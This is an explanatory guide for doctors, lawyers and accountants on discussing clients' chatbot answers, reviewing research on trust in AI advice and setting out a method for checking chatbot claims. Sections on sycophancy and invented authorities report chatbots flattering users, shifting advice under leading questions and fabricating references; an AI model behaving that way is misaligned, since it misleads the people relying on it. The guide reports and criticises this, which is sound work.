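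The physicians were judging their own appointments, and a rude patient could cause both the feeling and the bad result. But patients described something similar in a telephone survey of 3,209 American adults that Murray also led. *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017), a review of 18 studies, summarises the survey. Most patients who took information to a doctor felt more confident and more in control. When they thought the doctor felt threatened, 49% were seriously dissatisfied with the appointment, although only 4% thought the relationship had got worse.

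The review found that many patients feared the doctor would feel criticised or insulted, so they watched how the doctor behaved before deciding whether to mention what they had read. In a Swiss interview study, some patients suggested a diagnosis without saying where they had found it, and others silently checked the doctor's advice against their own research. In an Italian survey, only a quarter of the people who had searched online discussed the results with their doctor. If patients never mention online research to a doctor, they may be hiding it. Patients were more open when the doctor asked first, or when a relative was in the room.

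Open discussion is associated with higher satisfaction. In a study of 120 American rheumatology patients, both the patients and their doctors were happier with appointments in which they had talked about internet information. None of the 18 studies was a trial, though, and patients who already get on with their doctor are probably more willing to bring up what they have read. *How Patients With Schizophrenia Use the Internet* suggests that the existing relationship matters a lot, because patients who had a good one mostly took the doctor's reaction well, even when the doctor openly criticised the search. An adviser meeting a new client has not yet built that relationship. The client may also distrust the whole profession, and *Patient trust in the health system* found that patients with little trust in healthcare were more likely to see discussing online information as a threat to the relationship.

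Advisers seem to gain trust by admitting what they don't know. *A mixed methods systematic review of the effects of patient online self-diagnosing* reports that patients trusted GPs more when the GPs were honest that a generalist might not know some of the specialised material online. The same review cites a survey in which 57.5% of participants gave their physician a perfect trust score and still went online after their appointments, so looking something up is weak evidence that a client no longer trusts the adviser.

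### What changes with a chatbot

A chatbot's confident answer, built on the patient's own details, is harder for a doctor to set aside than a web page, which the doctor could fairly say didn't apply to this patient. In InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), the Australian GP and AI researcher David Fraile-Navarro says that patients who mention old illnesses and earlier tests can build up "a very rich picture".

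The patient can also go home, type what the doctor said into the chatbot and have a rebuttal the same day. But the patient's paraphrase may leave out the crucial part of the doctor's explanation. A couple of written sentences giving the reason for the advice will help the patient relay it more accurately than ten minutes of talk.

In other ways, the adviser is better off than before. A printout never showed what the patient had searched for, but a chatbot conversation includes the question. A client who arrives with a chatbot answer may also be following the chatbot's advice to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of how 41 models answer questions about mental health, found that 95% of answers to patients and caregivers recommended consulting one.

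Patients still fear offending their doctor now that they consult AI. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026), a study of an online health community, describes a member who repeatedly warned others never to confront their doctor with AI answers. Members learned to rework what AI had told them before raising it with their doctor.

The best evidence on how a chatbot affects an appointment comes from a randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered some patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor, and 17% of those patients used it. The chatbot usually attached warnings to antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. In line with that advice, patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription,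 from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. The change came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, which suggests that some doctors acted on what patients told them.

Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied, found communication less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The doctors also noticed less compliance, but they found these patients easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, so a doctor could easily think such an appointment had gone well.

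These survey samples were smaller than the main trial's, and several estimates are imprecise. Patients with access also bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as patients without it. The older finding about satisfaction may still hold, because it compared patients who did and didn't discuss their research, whereas Chen and colleagues compared patients who were and weren't offered a chatbot. But the trial is a good reason not to assume that well-prepared clients will be satisfied.

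### Why clients believe the answer

Laypeople can find a chatbot's legal advice more convincing than a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's and lawyers' answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who didn't know who had written the answers gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a second experiment, with 78 new participants, ChatGPT's lead was smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82.

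The other half of the first group, who knew the source of every answer, rated ChatGPT's answers and the lawyers' about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. If clients think the same way, an adviser who says "you got that from ChatGPT" has not given them a reason to doubt the answer. In a third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of answer apart better than chance, so they were not simply mistaking ChatGPT for a lawyer.

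In one of the 18 questions, a homeowner wanted to put up a coloured metal fence, but the council had refused permission. ChatGPT's answer recommended complying with the refusal. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area. Both answers cite legislation and read well, so a layperson who doesn't already know the rule can't see that ChatGPT's leaves out the homeowner's best argument.

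Studies of medical answers have found much the same. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source rated even inaccurate AI answers roughly as valid and trustworthy as doctors', and were willing to act on them. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which covered inflammatory bowel disease, physicians thought the doctors' answers were more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly higher.

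But people's trust in a chatbot can depend on the subject. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For general education, they trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as physicians' replies. When the message concerned a medical decision, they rated the chatbot's reply as slightly trustworthy at best 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. An adviser may therefore get further by moving the conversation from what is generally true to what this client should do.

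The participants in these experiments mostly read single answers to somebody else's problem. A real client has spent an evening on their own problem with a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Habit probably matters too. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% of the public trust chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as law and health, and that regular use was the strongest predictor of trust.

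### How advisers react

Advisers seem quick to take offence when a client consults a chatbot. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, each with roughly 180 to 300 people. Participants imagined that they had advised a client who then consulted either an AI system or another human adviser. They were less motivated to keep working with the client who had used AI, and thought that client less competent and less warm. This held even when the client had used AI only for background information.

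Only the first experiment used people with real experience as advisers, and no participant in any of the experiments faced an actual client. In the travel agency version, described in Monash University's *Revealed*, the client took up an hour of the travel agent's time and then booked the trip elsewhere. That would annoy most people, but participants minded more when the client had booked through an AI agent.

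Spassova told Monash that, for now, clients should not tell their advisers that they have consulted AI. This might spare a tourist a cool reception, but it is bad advice for a patient who has stopped taking a medicine or anyone relying on a wrong deadline, because an adviser can't correct a claim that nobody mentions. Advisers would do better to expect to feel irritated and keep it out of the conversation.

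In the survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference tools to clinicians, 87% of clinicians said that they already review AI material from patients and either explain how it compares with the evidence or work it into the discussion. Only 59% of patients said that the clinician had welcomed the information and engaged with it, while 39% said that the clinician had listened without fully engaging or had acknowledged it and moved on. The two groups were not describing the same appointments, so their accounts could both be accurate. A doctor who skims a page and says "I see" may also well count that as a review. Patients aged 18 to 24 brought AI material most often, but only 41% of them felt that clinicians took it seriously, compared with 86% of those aged 30 to 34.

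Chinese doctors describe themselves similarly. In *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai about why doctors sigh at AI diagnoses, 吕, 林 and 陈 (2026) report a survey by Fudan University's institute on ageing. Of the doctors surveyed, 48% said that when they disagreed with the AI content, they discussed it further with the patient, 20% said they explained the difference in detail, and 2.67% said they rejected the content outright. The article gives no sample size, but all the percentages fit a sample of 75 or a multiple of it, so the 2.67% may be only two doctors.

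*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) reports a survey of 524 American adults. Fifty-eight per cent described their doctor's reaction to AI information as collaborative, and fewer than one in ten called it dismissive or defensive. These percentages deserve little weight because they cover all 524 participants, many of whom had probably never seen their doctor react to AI information. KFF's much better poll found that only about a third of American adults had used a chatbot for health at all.

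### The conversation in order

Practitioners in different fields give similar advice on running the conversation. Emily Kirkpatrick, who teaches AI in medicine at Adelaide University, told InSight+ that she asks whether the patient has used AI and then follows four steps: acknowledge the work, explore what the patient typed in and why, assess the answer, and make a shared plan. The order below differs slightly because an adviser can't say what is good about an answer before reading it. No one has tested this advice as a protocol, but it fits the research on printouts.

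**Advisers should ask to see the question as well as the answer.** Hatley calls reviewing the client's prompts the first and easiest step, and Fraile-Navarro tells patients, "Bring me the conversation." In another question from Schneiders' experiments, someone wrote that their father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT's answer repeated the name and said the section dealt with obstructing the road. The lawyer concluded that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of the traffic orders for a particular road. The mistake began in the question, and an adviser who saw only the answer could have spent a long time looking for it. Adviser and client should read the conversation together, because an adviser who takes it away to check will seem to be grading the client.

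**Asking what worries the client.** In *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), the New York urologist Ashwin Ramaswamy says that patients want relief "from the burden of uncertainty". One of his patients was due to have surgery for large bladder stones and a badly obstructed prostate. After an unexpected trip to the emergency department, the patient started researching with AI and asked about a different procedure, prostate artery embolisation, which would have left some of his problems untreated. He may have asked because the emergency had frightened him, and a doctor could explain the drawbacks of embolisation perfectly without noticing that.

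The client may also have told the chatbot something they have not told the adviser. In experiments that MIT Sloan describes, most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI, but the preference reversed when they had to reveal something embarrassing. A useful question is, "Is there anything you put in there that we haven't talked about?"

**The adviser should say specifically what the client has right**, because general praise for doing some research sounds like a preamble to dismissal. 吕 and colleagues report a case in which the family of a patient with stomach cancer had used AI before the operation and insisted that the surgeon remove at least 30 lymph nodes. The demand had some basis, since researchers have studied whether removing more nodes improves the outlook. The surgeon, Zhu Mansheng, could safely concede that much, which would give the family less reason to distrust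 what he said next. If the adviser doesn't know whether a point is right, they should say so and promise to check it.

**The professional can explain what is missing.** For the stomach cancer family, that was the stage of the tumour and how many nodes the surgeon would be able to find. Zhu might say, "You're right that the number matters. In an early cancer there may not be thirty to find, so I'll take out what I should and show you the count afterwards."

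Sometimes a doctor finds what the chatbot missed by examining the patient. Another patient in the Yicai article had hurt their back and rested flat because DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, suggested a muscle strain. The doctor examined the patient, found a joint problem in the legs and treated it, and the patient improved. Deng Na, a Beijing doctor, says that when doctors explain that an AI diagnosis needs to be confirmed with tests, most patients accept this.

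In law, the chatbot often lacks a fact that the client didn't think worth typing. In *Your client has already asked AI. Use it*, Cooke (2026) imagines the owner of a 30-person engineering firm who brings her lawyer 11 pages of chatbot analysis. According to the analysis, a man she dismissed has no case against her, and she ought to contest his claim as a matter of principle, but she has two of the three important points wrong. Cooke calls the printout "the most candid intake form you will ever receive". If it shows that she described the man's repeated lateness in detail but never mentioned whether she had warned him, the lawyer can see how angry she is and knows to ask about warnings.

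Before the client leaves, the adviser and client should agree on what the adviser will check, when the client will hear back, and what would change the advice. Hatley suggests documenting the correction when a client came in firmly believing something else. A short note also gives the client an accurate version of the advice to reread, though a lawyer should remind them not to paste it into a chatbot.

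### Where it goes wrong

An adviser who dismisses the chatbot's answer can quickly lose the client's confidence without noticing, because the client stops mentioning the chatbot and the adviser takes the silence for agreement. The signs that the client is still consulting it are small, such as oddly technical questions or a theory credited to a friend. In the studies that Tan and Goonawardene reviewed, doctors who resisted talking about online findings left patients more anxious, confused and frustrated. Patients who say they will ask AI have still come to hear what a doctor thinks, but Goldman's question to them, "Then why are you here?", makes them less likely to say so.

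Arguing with the chatbot point by point looks more respectful, but the meeting then follows the chatbot's document and ends before anyone has discussed what the client should do. A few days later, the client sends a longer document replying to the adviser's replies. Ritchie (2026), a Canadian lawyer, describes the temptation to argue this way in *When Clients Bring Their Own AI*. Twice in one week, a client pasted Ritchie's legal advice into the free version of ChatGPT and asked him about all the issues that came back. He thought it was "probably a waste of time" to unpack everything that was unhelpful about them.

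Hatley points out that a lawyer's duties of competence and communication include identifying and correcting misunderstandings so that clients can make informed decisions. Because the duty concerns decisions, it need not conflict with Ritchie's view. If a client brings 20 points and two could affect whether to settle, the lawyer should answer those two properly, say briefly why the other 18 don't change the advice, and offer to discuss any that still trouble the client. One correction often resolves several points at once. In Hatley's example, one spouse lives in Virginia and the other in Texas, and the chatbot blends the two states' rules. Once the lawyer explains which state's law applies, the client can set aside every point based on the other state's law.

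Ritchie is therefore right that a lawyer needn't rebut every point. But the lawyer still has to read them all, because the one that matters may be far down the list.

Giving in is the most comfortable mistake, since everyone may leave happy. Murray and colleagues found that physicians at least partly granted 63% of the requests they considered inappropriate for the patient's health. Some of the partial concessions may have been sensible compromises, but physicians had a clear incentive to give in. None of those who did everything the patient wanted said the relationship had suffered, compared with 27% of those who refused altogether. Physicians also found that refusing took a long time.

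An adviser who changes their mind because the client has a good argument or a new fact is doing the job properly. An adviser who has merely given in changes the recommendation in the file without changing the reasons for it.

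## Checking whether the chatbot is right

After the first conversation, the adviser usually owes the client an answer on two or three points. The adviser has to check particular statements in the chatbot's document, because a long answer is often right in some places and wrong in others. An overall judgment of the document isn't enough for the client to decide whether to sign the lease.

Typing the client's question into the chatbot again is a poor check, because an adviser who gets a different answer still doesn't know which is right. Mesut Cicek and colleagues repeatedly asked the free version of ChatGPT whether research supported particular hypotheses, using ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that the answers changed from one attempt to the next and that accuracy was similar in both years.

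### Five steps

1. Break the answer into single propositions, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Write down the facts that each proposition assumes, and ask the client about any they did not type in.
3. Check which country or state the rule comes from, and whether it was in force on the date that matters. For a tax return, that date is in the tax year, not the day the client asked.
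4. Find the authority, such as a statute, case or clinical guideline, in an official or professional source. Confirm that it exists, that it says what the chatbot claims, and that it applies to this client.
5. Ask whether the advice would change if the proposition were true.

The adviser can save time on a long document by asking the fifth question first, because many of its statements would make no difference even if they were correct.

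Suppose a couple in Kent are building a two-storey house, and their architect has specified larch cladding. They describe the walls to a chatbot and ask whether the design is legal. The chatbot replies that the design breaches regulation 7(2) of the Building Regulations 2010, which bans combustible materials in external walls. The couple tell the architect to redraw the walls for free, and they withhold payment of the last invoice.

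The chatbot's answer contains three claims: that the regulations ban combustible materials in external walls, that larch is combustible, and that the ban covers this house. The first is roughly right and the second is right. The third depends on the building's height, which the couple didn't give the chatbot.

The house is in England and the ban took effect in 2018, so neither place nor date rules out the ban. The architect then looks up the text and finds that regulation 7(2) covers only a "relevant building". Regulation 7(4) defines this as one with a storey at least 18 metres above ground level that contains homes or certain other living accommodation. The top floor of this house is three metres up, so regulation 7(2) does not cover it.

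The architect was probably sure of this already, but the claim would have changed every outside wall, so it was worth spending ten minutes to check. The architect should also check related rules, because the couple's real worry is fire. Under official guidance, the surface of a wall within a metre of the boundary should perform better in a fire than untreated larch usually does. This house is four metres from the boundary, so that doesn't apply. If the house were 80 centimetres away, the drawing would have had a problem, even though the couple were wrong about regulation 7(2).

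The architect could reply, "You're right that there is a ban on combustible cladding, and that includes larch. But it covers residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up, and your top floor is only three metres up. I've marked the definition for you."

### Missing facts

A chatbot can be capable of producing the right answer and still not help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. Everyone had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

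Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

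Part of the problem was what users typed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, but the chatbot sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the user sent to emergency care had described "the worst headache I've ever had".

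Users also often failed to pick out the right condition from the models' suggestions. The models' answers included a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but about two thirds of all the suggestions were wrong.

The participants were not ill, and all three models date from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since dealt with some of the problems. But a newer model still can't use a symptom the patient doesn't mention unless it asks the right question.

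The adviser should check how the chatbot used the client's facts as carefully as its general statements. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified the causes of 928 wrong diagnoses made by seven older models. For the stronger models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o), more than 90% of errors came from ignoring or misreading a key clue, and at most 4% came from a lack of knowledge. A doctor who checked only the general medical statements in those answers would have missed most of the errors.

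A chatbot's answer can be accurate but still cost a client money if it leaves something out. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot answers the question the taxpayer asks. If the taxpayer doesn't know that a credit exists, it may never come up. An accountant should therefore look for what the client could have claimed as well as what the client got wrong.

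### Leading questions and sycophancy

Some participants in Bean's trial asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the chatbot considered. Mentioning that family or friends played down the symptoms can also affect the answer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by adding such remarks to some cases. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care shifted 13.3% of the time with a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the shifted answers were still clinically acceptable, and the researchers found no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

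Sycophancy can push the answer the same way even if the client asks a neutral question. In the *Science* study of 11 models, people became more certain that they were right, but the study dealt with personal conflicts, not law or tax. It is therefore most relevant when a client asks whether they behaved reasonably or deserve to win. A chatbot has less room to flatter when a client asks how many days they have to appeal.

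Joshua Youngblood, an American tax adviser, suspects that chatbots are sycophantic when they answer tax questions too. One of his clients got into trouble after a chatbot wrongly said that crypto income under $3,000 need not be reported. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "ChatGPT is really good at telling you what you want to hear." Sycophancy may explain the error, but the chatbot could also have confused two thresholds.

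An adviser who suspects sycophancy can have the client ask the chatbot the same question from the other side's point of view. If the answer was "clearly fair" when an employer asked about a dismissal, and is "clearly unfair" when the employee seems to be asking, neither answer is very reliable.

A chatbot's stated confidence is no help in judging whether it is right. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence, and 95.6% of the 1,665 ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots treated as less urgent. One participant in Bean's trial justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

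### The wrong place or the wrong year

In one conversation in Bean's trial, the chatbot recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK. Jurisdiction mistakes are harder to notice in tax. Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes tests by the personal finance company NerdWallet in which chatbots told American taxpayers to file in the wrong state. One apparently relied on the location of the tester's VPN, a service that can make a computer appear to be somewhere else.

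A model's training may matter too. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tested 19 models on Chinese tax practice, and the Chinese models did better on tasks involving Chinese tax terms and policies. A client in a small country may be in a similar position to a Chinese taxpayer using an American chatbot, especially if most online writing about a tax concerns the United States.

The NerdWallet testers also got answers based on outdated rules. Chatbots told them that a new electric car qualified for a tax credit that had already ended, and that $10,000 of overtime pay wasn't deductible when it was. Congress had changed both rules in 2025. An outdated answer can be hard to spot because the client may find old articles that support it.

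### Invented authorities and guesses

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, a 2023 study, found that 47% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fabricated and another 46% were real but inaccurate. A professional who confirms that a cited paper or case exists therefore still needs to check that the reference is accurate.

Lawyers have an extra reason to read the authority themselves, because the High Court in London has criticised a solicitor for relying on his client's unchecked research.

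A chatbot can cite an invented case for an ordinary principle of contract law. A lawyer who finds that the case doesn't exist still has to check the principle, because the client may be right about it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test, which consists of factual questions in fields including law and health. A model loses marks for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get fully right, including those it declined to answer.

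Hallucination rates varied widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share listed, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was only 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong, which is about two thirds of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model can thus get many questions right and still often give a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second for the share of questions they got right, but that ranking doesn't measure how often they answer wrongly instead of declining.

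Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would get about 68 right and 22 wrong, and would not fully answer the other ten, so a rate of two thirds does not mean that two thirds of answers are wrong. By its scores, Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 59 right and five wrong. A client using the Claude model would have 90 answers and could not tell which 22 were wrong.

Hallucination rates from different tests can't be compared. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. A client may correctly quote a low rate from a company's website, but that rate won't show how often the chatbot is wrong about their kind of problem.

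### Tests of medical answers

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

The 64 responses behind that figure came from only four emergency cases, covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. The study shows that the chatbot can miss a developing emergency, which is serious, but it does not show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

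The format of the test also matters. David Fraile-Navarro, the Australian GP who asks patients to bring him the conversation, ran the same 60 cases through six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). The models gave an acceptable answer about 82% of the time with the original prompt, which made them choose one of four letters. On the four emergency cases, they recommended care that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses.

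When the models responded to the same emergencies in ordinary prose, that figure rose to 50%. But every miss was a recommendation to see a doctor that day, one grade below going to an emergency department immediately. In 60% of the prose answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A doctor reading such a conversation should therefore find out whether the patient did the check.

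In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models usually got the final diagnosis right once they had all the findings, and their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. They did much worse at listing the possible diagnoses at the start, where failure rates often exceeded 80%.

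A list failed if it left out one correct item or included one wrong one, so an 80% failure rate doesn't mean the main suggestion was wrong 80% of the time. The researchers also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, which many patients would have on. Even so, if a patient brings a chatbot's diagnosis based on early symptoms, the doctor should ask what else could be causing them.

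For a widely quoted audit in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok a total of 250 questions in February 2025. Half of the answers were problematic and 20% were highly so, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to strain the models, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, so a doctor has more reason to worry about a chatbot's supplement plan than about its explanation of a vaccine.

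Newer models still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems.

| Model | Acceptable advice on urgency | High-risk cases treated as less urgent |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 89% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75% | 22% |

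The right-hand column is based on only 50 responses per model, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 by the time the study appeared. Research will probably always be a little behind the chatbots patients use, and a doctor can't assume that a new version has fixed a fault or that the fault remains.

### Tests in tax and law

NerdWallet's test for the 2026 tax season suggests that the type of question matters more than the brand of chatbot. Three testers each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity seven questions. All three chatbots were nearly perfect on the three questions from an official practice quiz for tax preparers. The answers with wrong states and outdated rules came in the four open-ended questions, where the chatbot had to gather facts about an invented taxpayer. One was a student in Massachusetts with a summer job in New York and some gambling winnings.

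In a larger, older test, ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude averaged 70% on 550 questions about tax and personal finance, the researchers write in DC Journal. An accountant can reasonably worry less about a chatbot's definition of an allowance than about its statement that the client qualifies for one.

One widely repeated result about tax fails the fourth step of the procedure. Shibu writes that a Loyola University Chicago study asked chatbots how much of a home sale is exempt from capital gains tax, and that they were wrong about two thirds of the time. The study appears to be *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025), in which the researchers gave GPT-4o a much harder task: finding a known drafting flaw in the relevant section of the US tax code, which they supplied.

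A married couple can normally exclude up to $500,000 of gain when they sell their home. Suppose the husband meets the two-year residence rule, but the wife has lived there for only one year when her job forces them to move. The law can be read as letting them exclude the full $500,000, or as letting them exclude $250,000 for him and $125,000 for her, a total of $375,000. The tax authority has since adopted the second reading in its regulations.

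GPT-4o found the flaw with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase, and the researchers ran each prompt once. The press claim that it was "wrong two thirds of the time" therefore rests on two failures in three attempts by one model, at a task few taxpayers would give it. An accountant who quotes that claim to a client makes the same kind of mistake as a client who quotes a chatbot without checking.

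There is less evidence on law. The experiments by Schneiders and colleagues measured whether people would act on ChatGPT's legal advice, not whether the advice was correct. PLANADVISER reports a test in which ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI Mode and Perplexity answered questions about wills and trusts. Claude did best, with an A or a B on 69% of its answers and an F on 4%.

The chatbots did well on general questions, such as what makes a good trustee, but worse on specific ones. The answers to "Does my trust legally need to be notarized?" got one A, one D and two Fs, and no answer about which documents to change after having another child got above a C. A client could easily get a sensible explanation of trusts and a wrong answer about their own trust in the same conversation.

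### When the chatbot is right

AI models diagnosed more accurately than clinicians in roughly a third of the studies in a 2025 review by Shan and colleagues, cited in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). The models' accuracy ranged from 25% to 97.8%, so an average would mean little.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared experts' and chatbots' answers to patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.3% of the experts' answers as incorrect and 5.4% of the chatbots'. They marked none of the answers from ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4 as incorrect. The graders counted an answer as incorrect if it left out key information, which probably favoured chatbots because they tend to write more. A patient who needed that information would also benefit from the fuller answer.

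In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a British comparison from November 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies. The NHS 111 online symptom checker missed one, recommending a call with a nurse for acute glaucoma, which can cause blindness within hours or days. Five cases are very few, but a doctor who refers patients to NHS 111 online should know that it makes mistakes too.

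Chatbot advice has also helped real patients. Riddle's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), a report for the American radio network NPR, describes how Bethany Crystal woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed a rare autoimmune disorder that can cause bleeding, and Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent.

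Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, told Riddle that he often hears of chatbots spotting rare conditions. Doctors learn to expect common illnesses, and a short appointment leaves little time to consider anything else. But people are more likely to talk about a rare diagnosis that proved correct than one that a blood test ruled out. The same report describes a patient whose chatbot suggested ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug, for treatable testicular cancer.

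The chatbots' advantage tends to shrink when the question depends on the particular patient. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, published in September 2026, tested models and doctors on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on detailed patient cases even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians also did better than ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment.

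Andrew Parsons, a doctor, thinks doctors are still better at weighing treatment options (*AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, The Conversation, 2026). A doctor could therefore accept a chatbot's diagnosis but disagree with the treatment it recommends.

Chatbots also help taxpayers. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in Dallas County in which an AI chatbot raised the share of households that appealed against their property tax from 41.4% to 50.5%. An appeal may fail, but households have to file one to have a chance of winning. The effect was smaller for less-educated households, so the clients who most need this help may benefit least.

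Robert Shpiner, the doctor interviewed by Patient Care Online, suggests telling the patient "Claude was right about this" when the chatbot is right. The adviser should then correct their own advice and find out why they missed the point, because other clients may have received the same advice.

### How much checking is worth it

An adviser should check a claim when the chance of a real error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. If there is a 2% chance that an accountant has made a £30,000 mistake, the expected loss is £600, so a £250 check is worthwhile.

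Whether a chatbot's claim is worth checking depends on the chance that the adviser's own advice is wrong. Even a chatbot that is usually wrong can raise a point worth checking, as these invented examples show.

| The client's chatbot claims that | Chance that the advice is wrong | Loss if it is | Value of a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The deadline to sue is a month earlier | 0.5% | £200,000 | £1,000 | £40 |
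| The business missed a tax allowance | 2% | £30,000 | £600 | £250 |
| A contract clause could be clearer | 10% | £300 | £30 | £100 |

The first two claims are worth checking. The third is the most likely to be right, and checking it would cost the client £100 to avoid an average loss of £30.

Nobody knows these percentages exactly, and people tend to underestimate the chance that they are wrong. It is easier to work backwards from the costs. A £250 check against a £30,000 loss breaks even at a chance of about 0.8%, so the accountant can skip it only if they are more than 99% sure they are right. They should find it hard to be that sure if the rule changed recently, the client has just mentioned a new fact, or they were working from memory.

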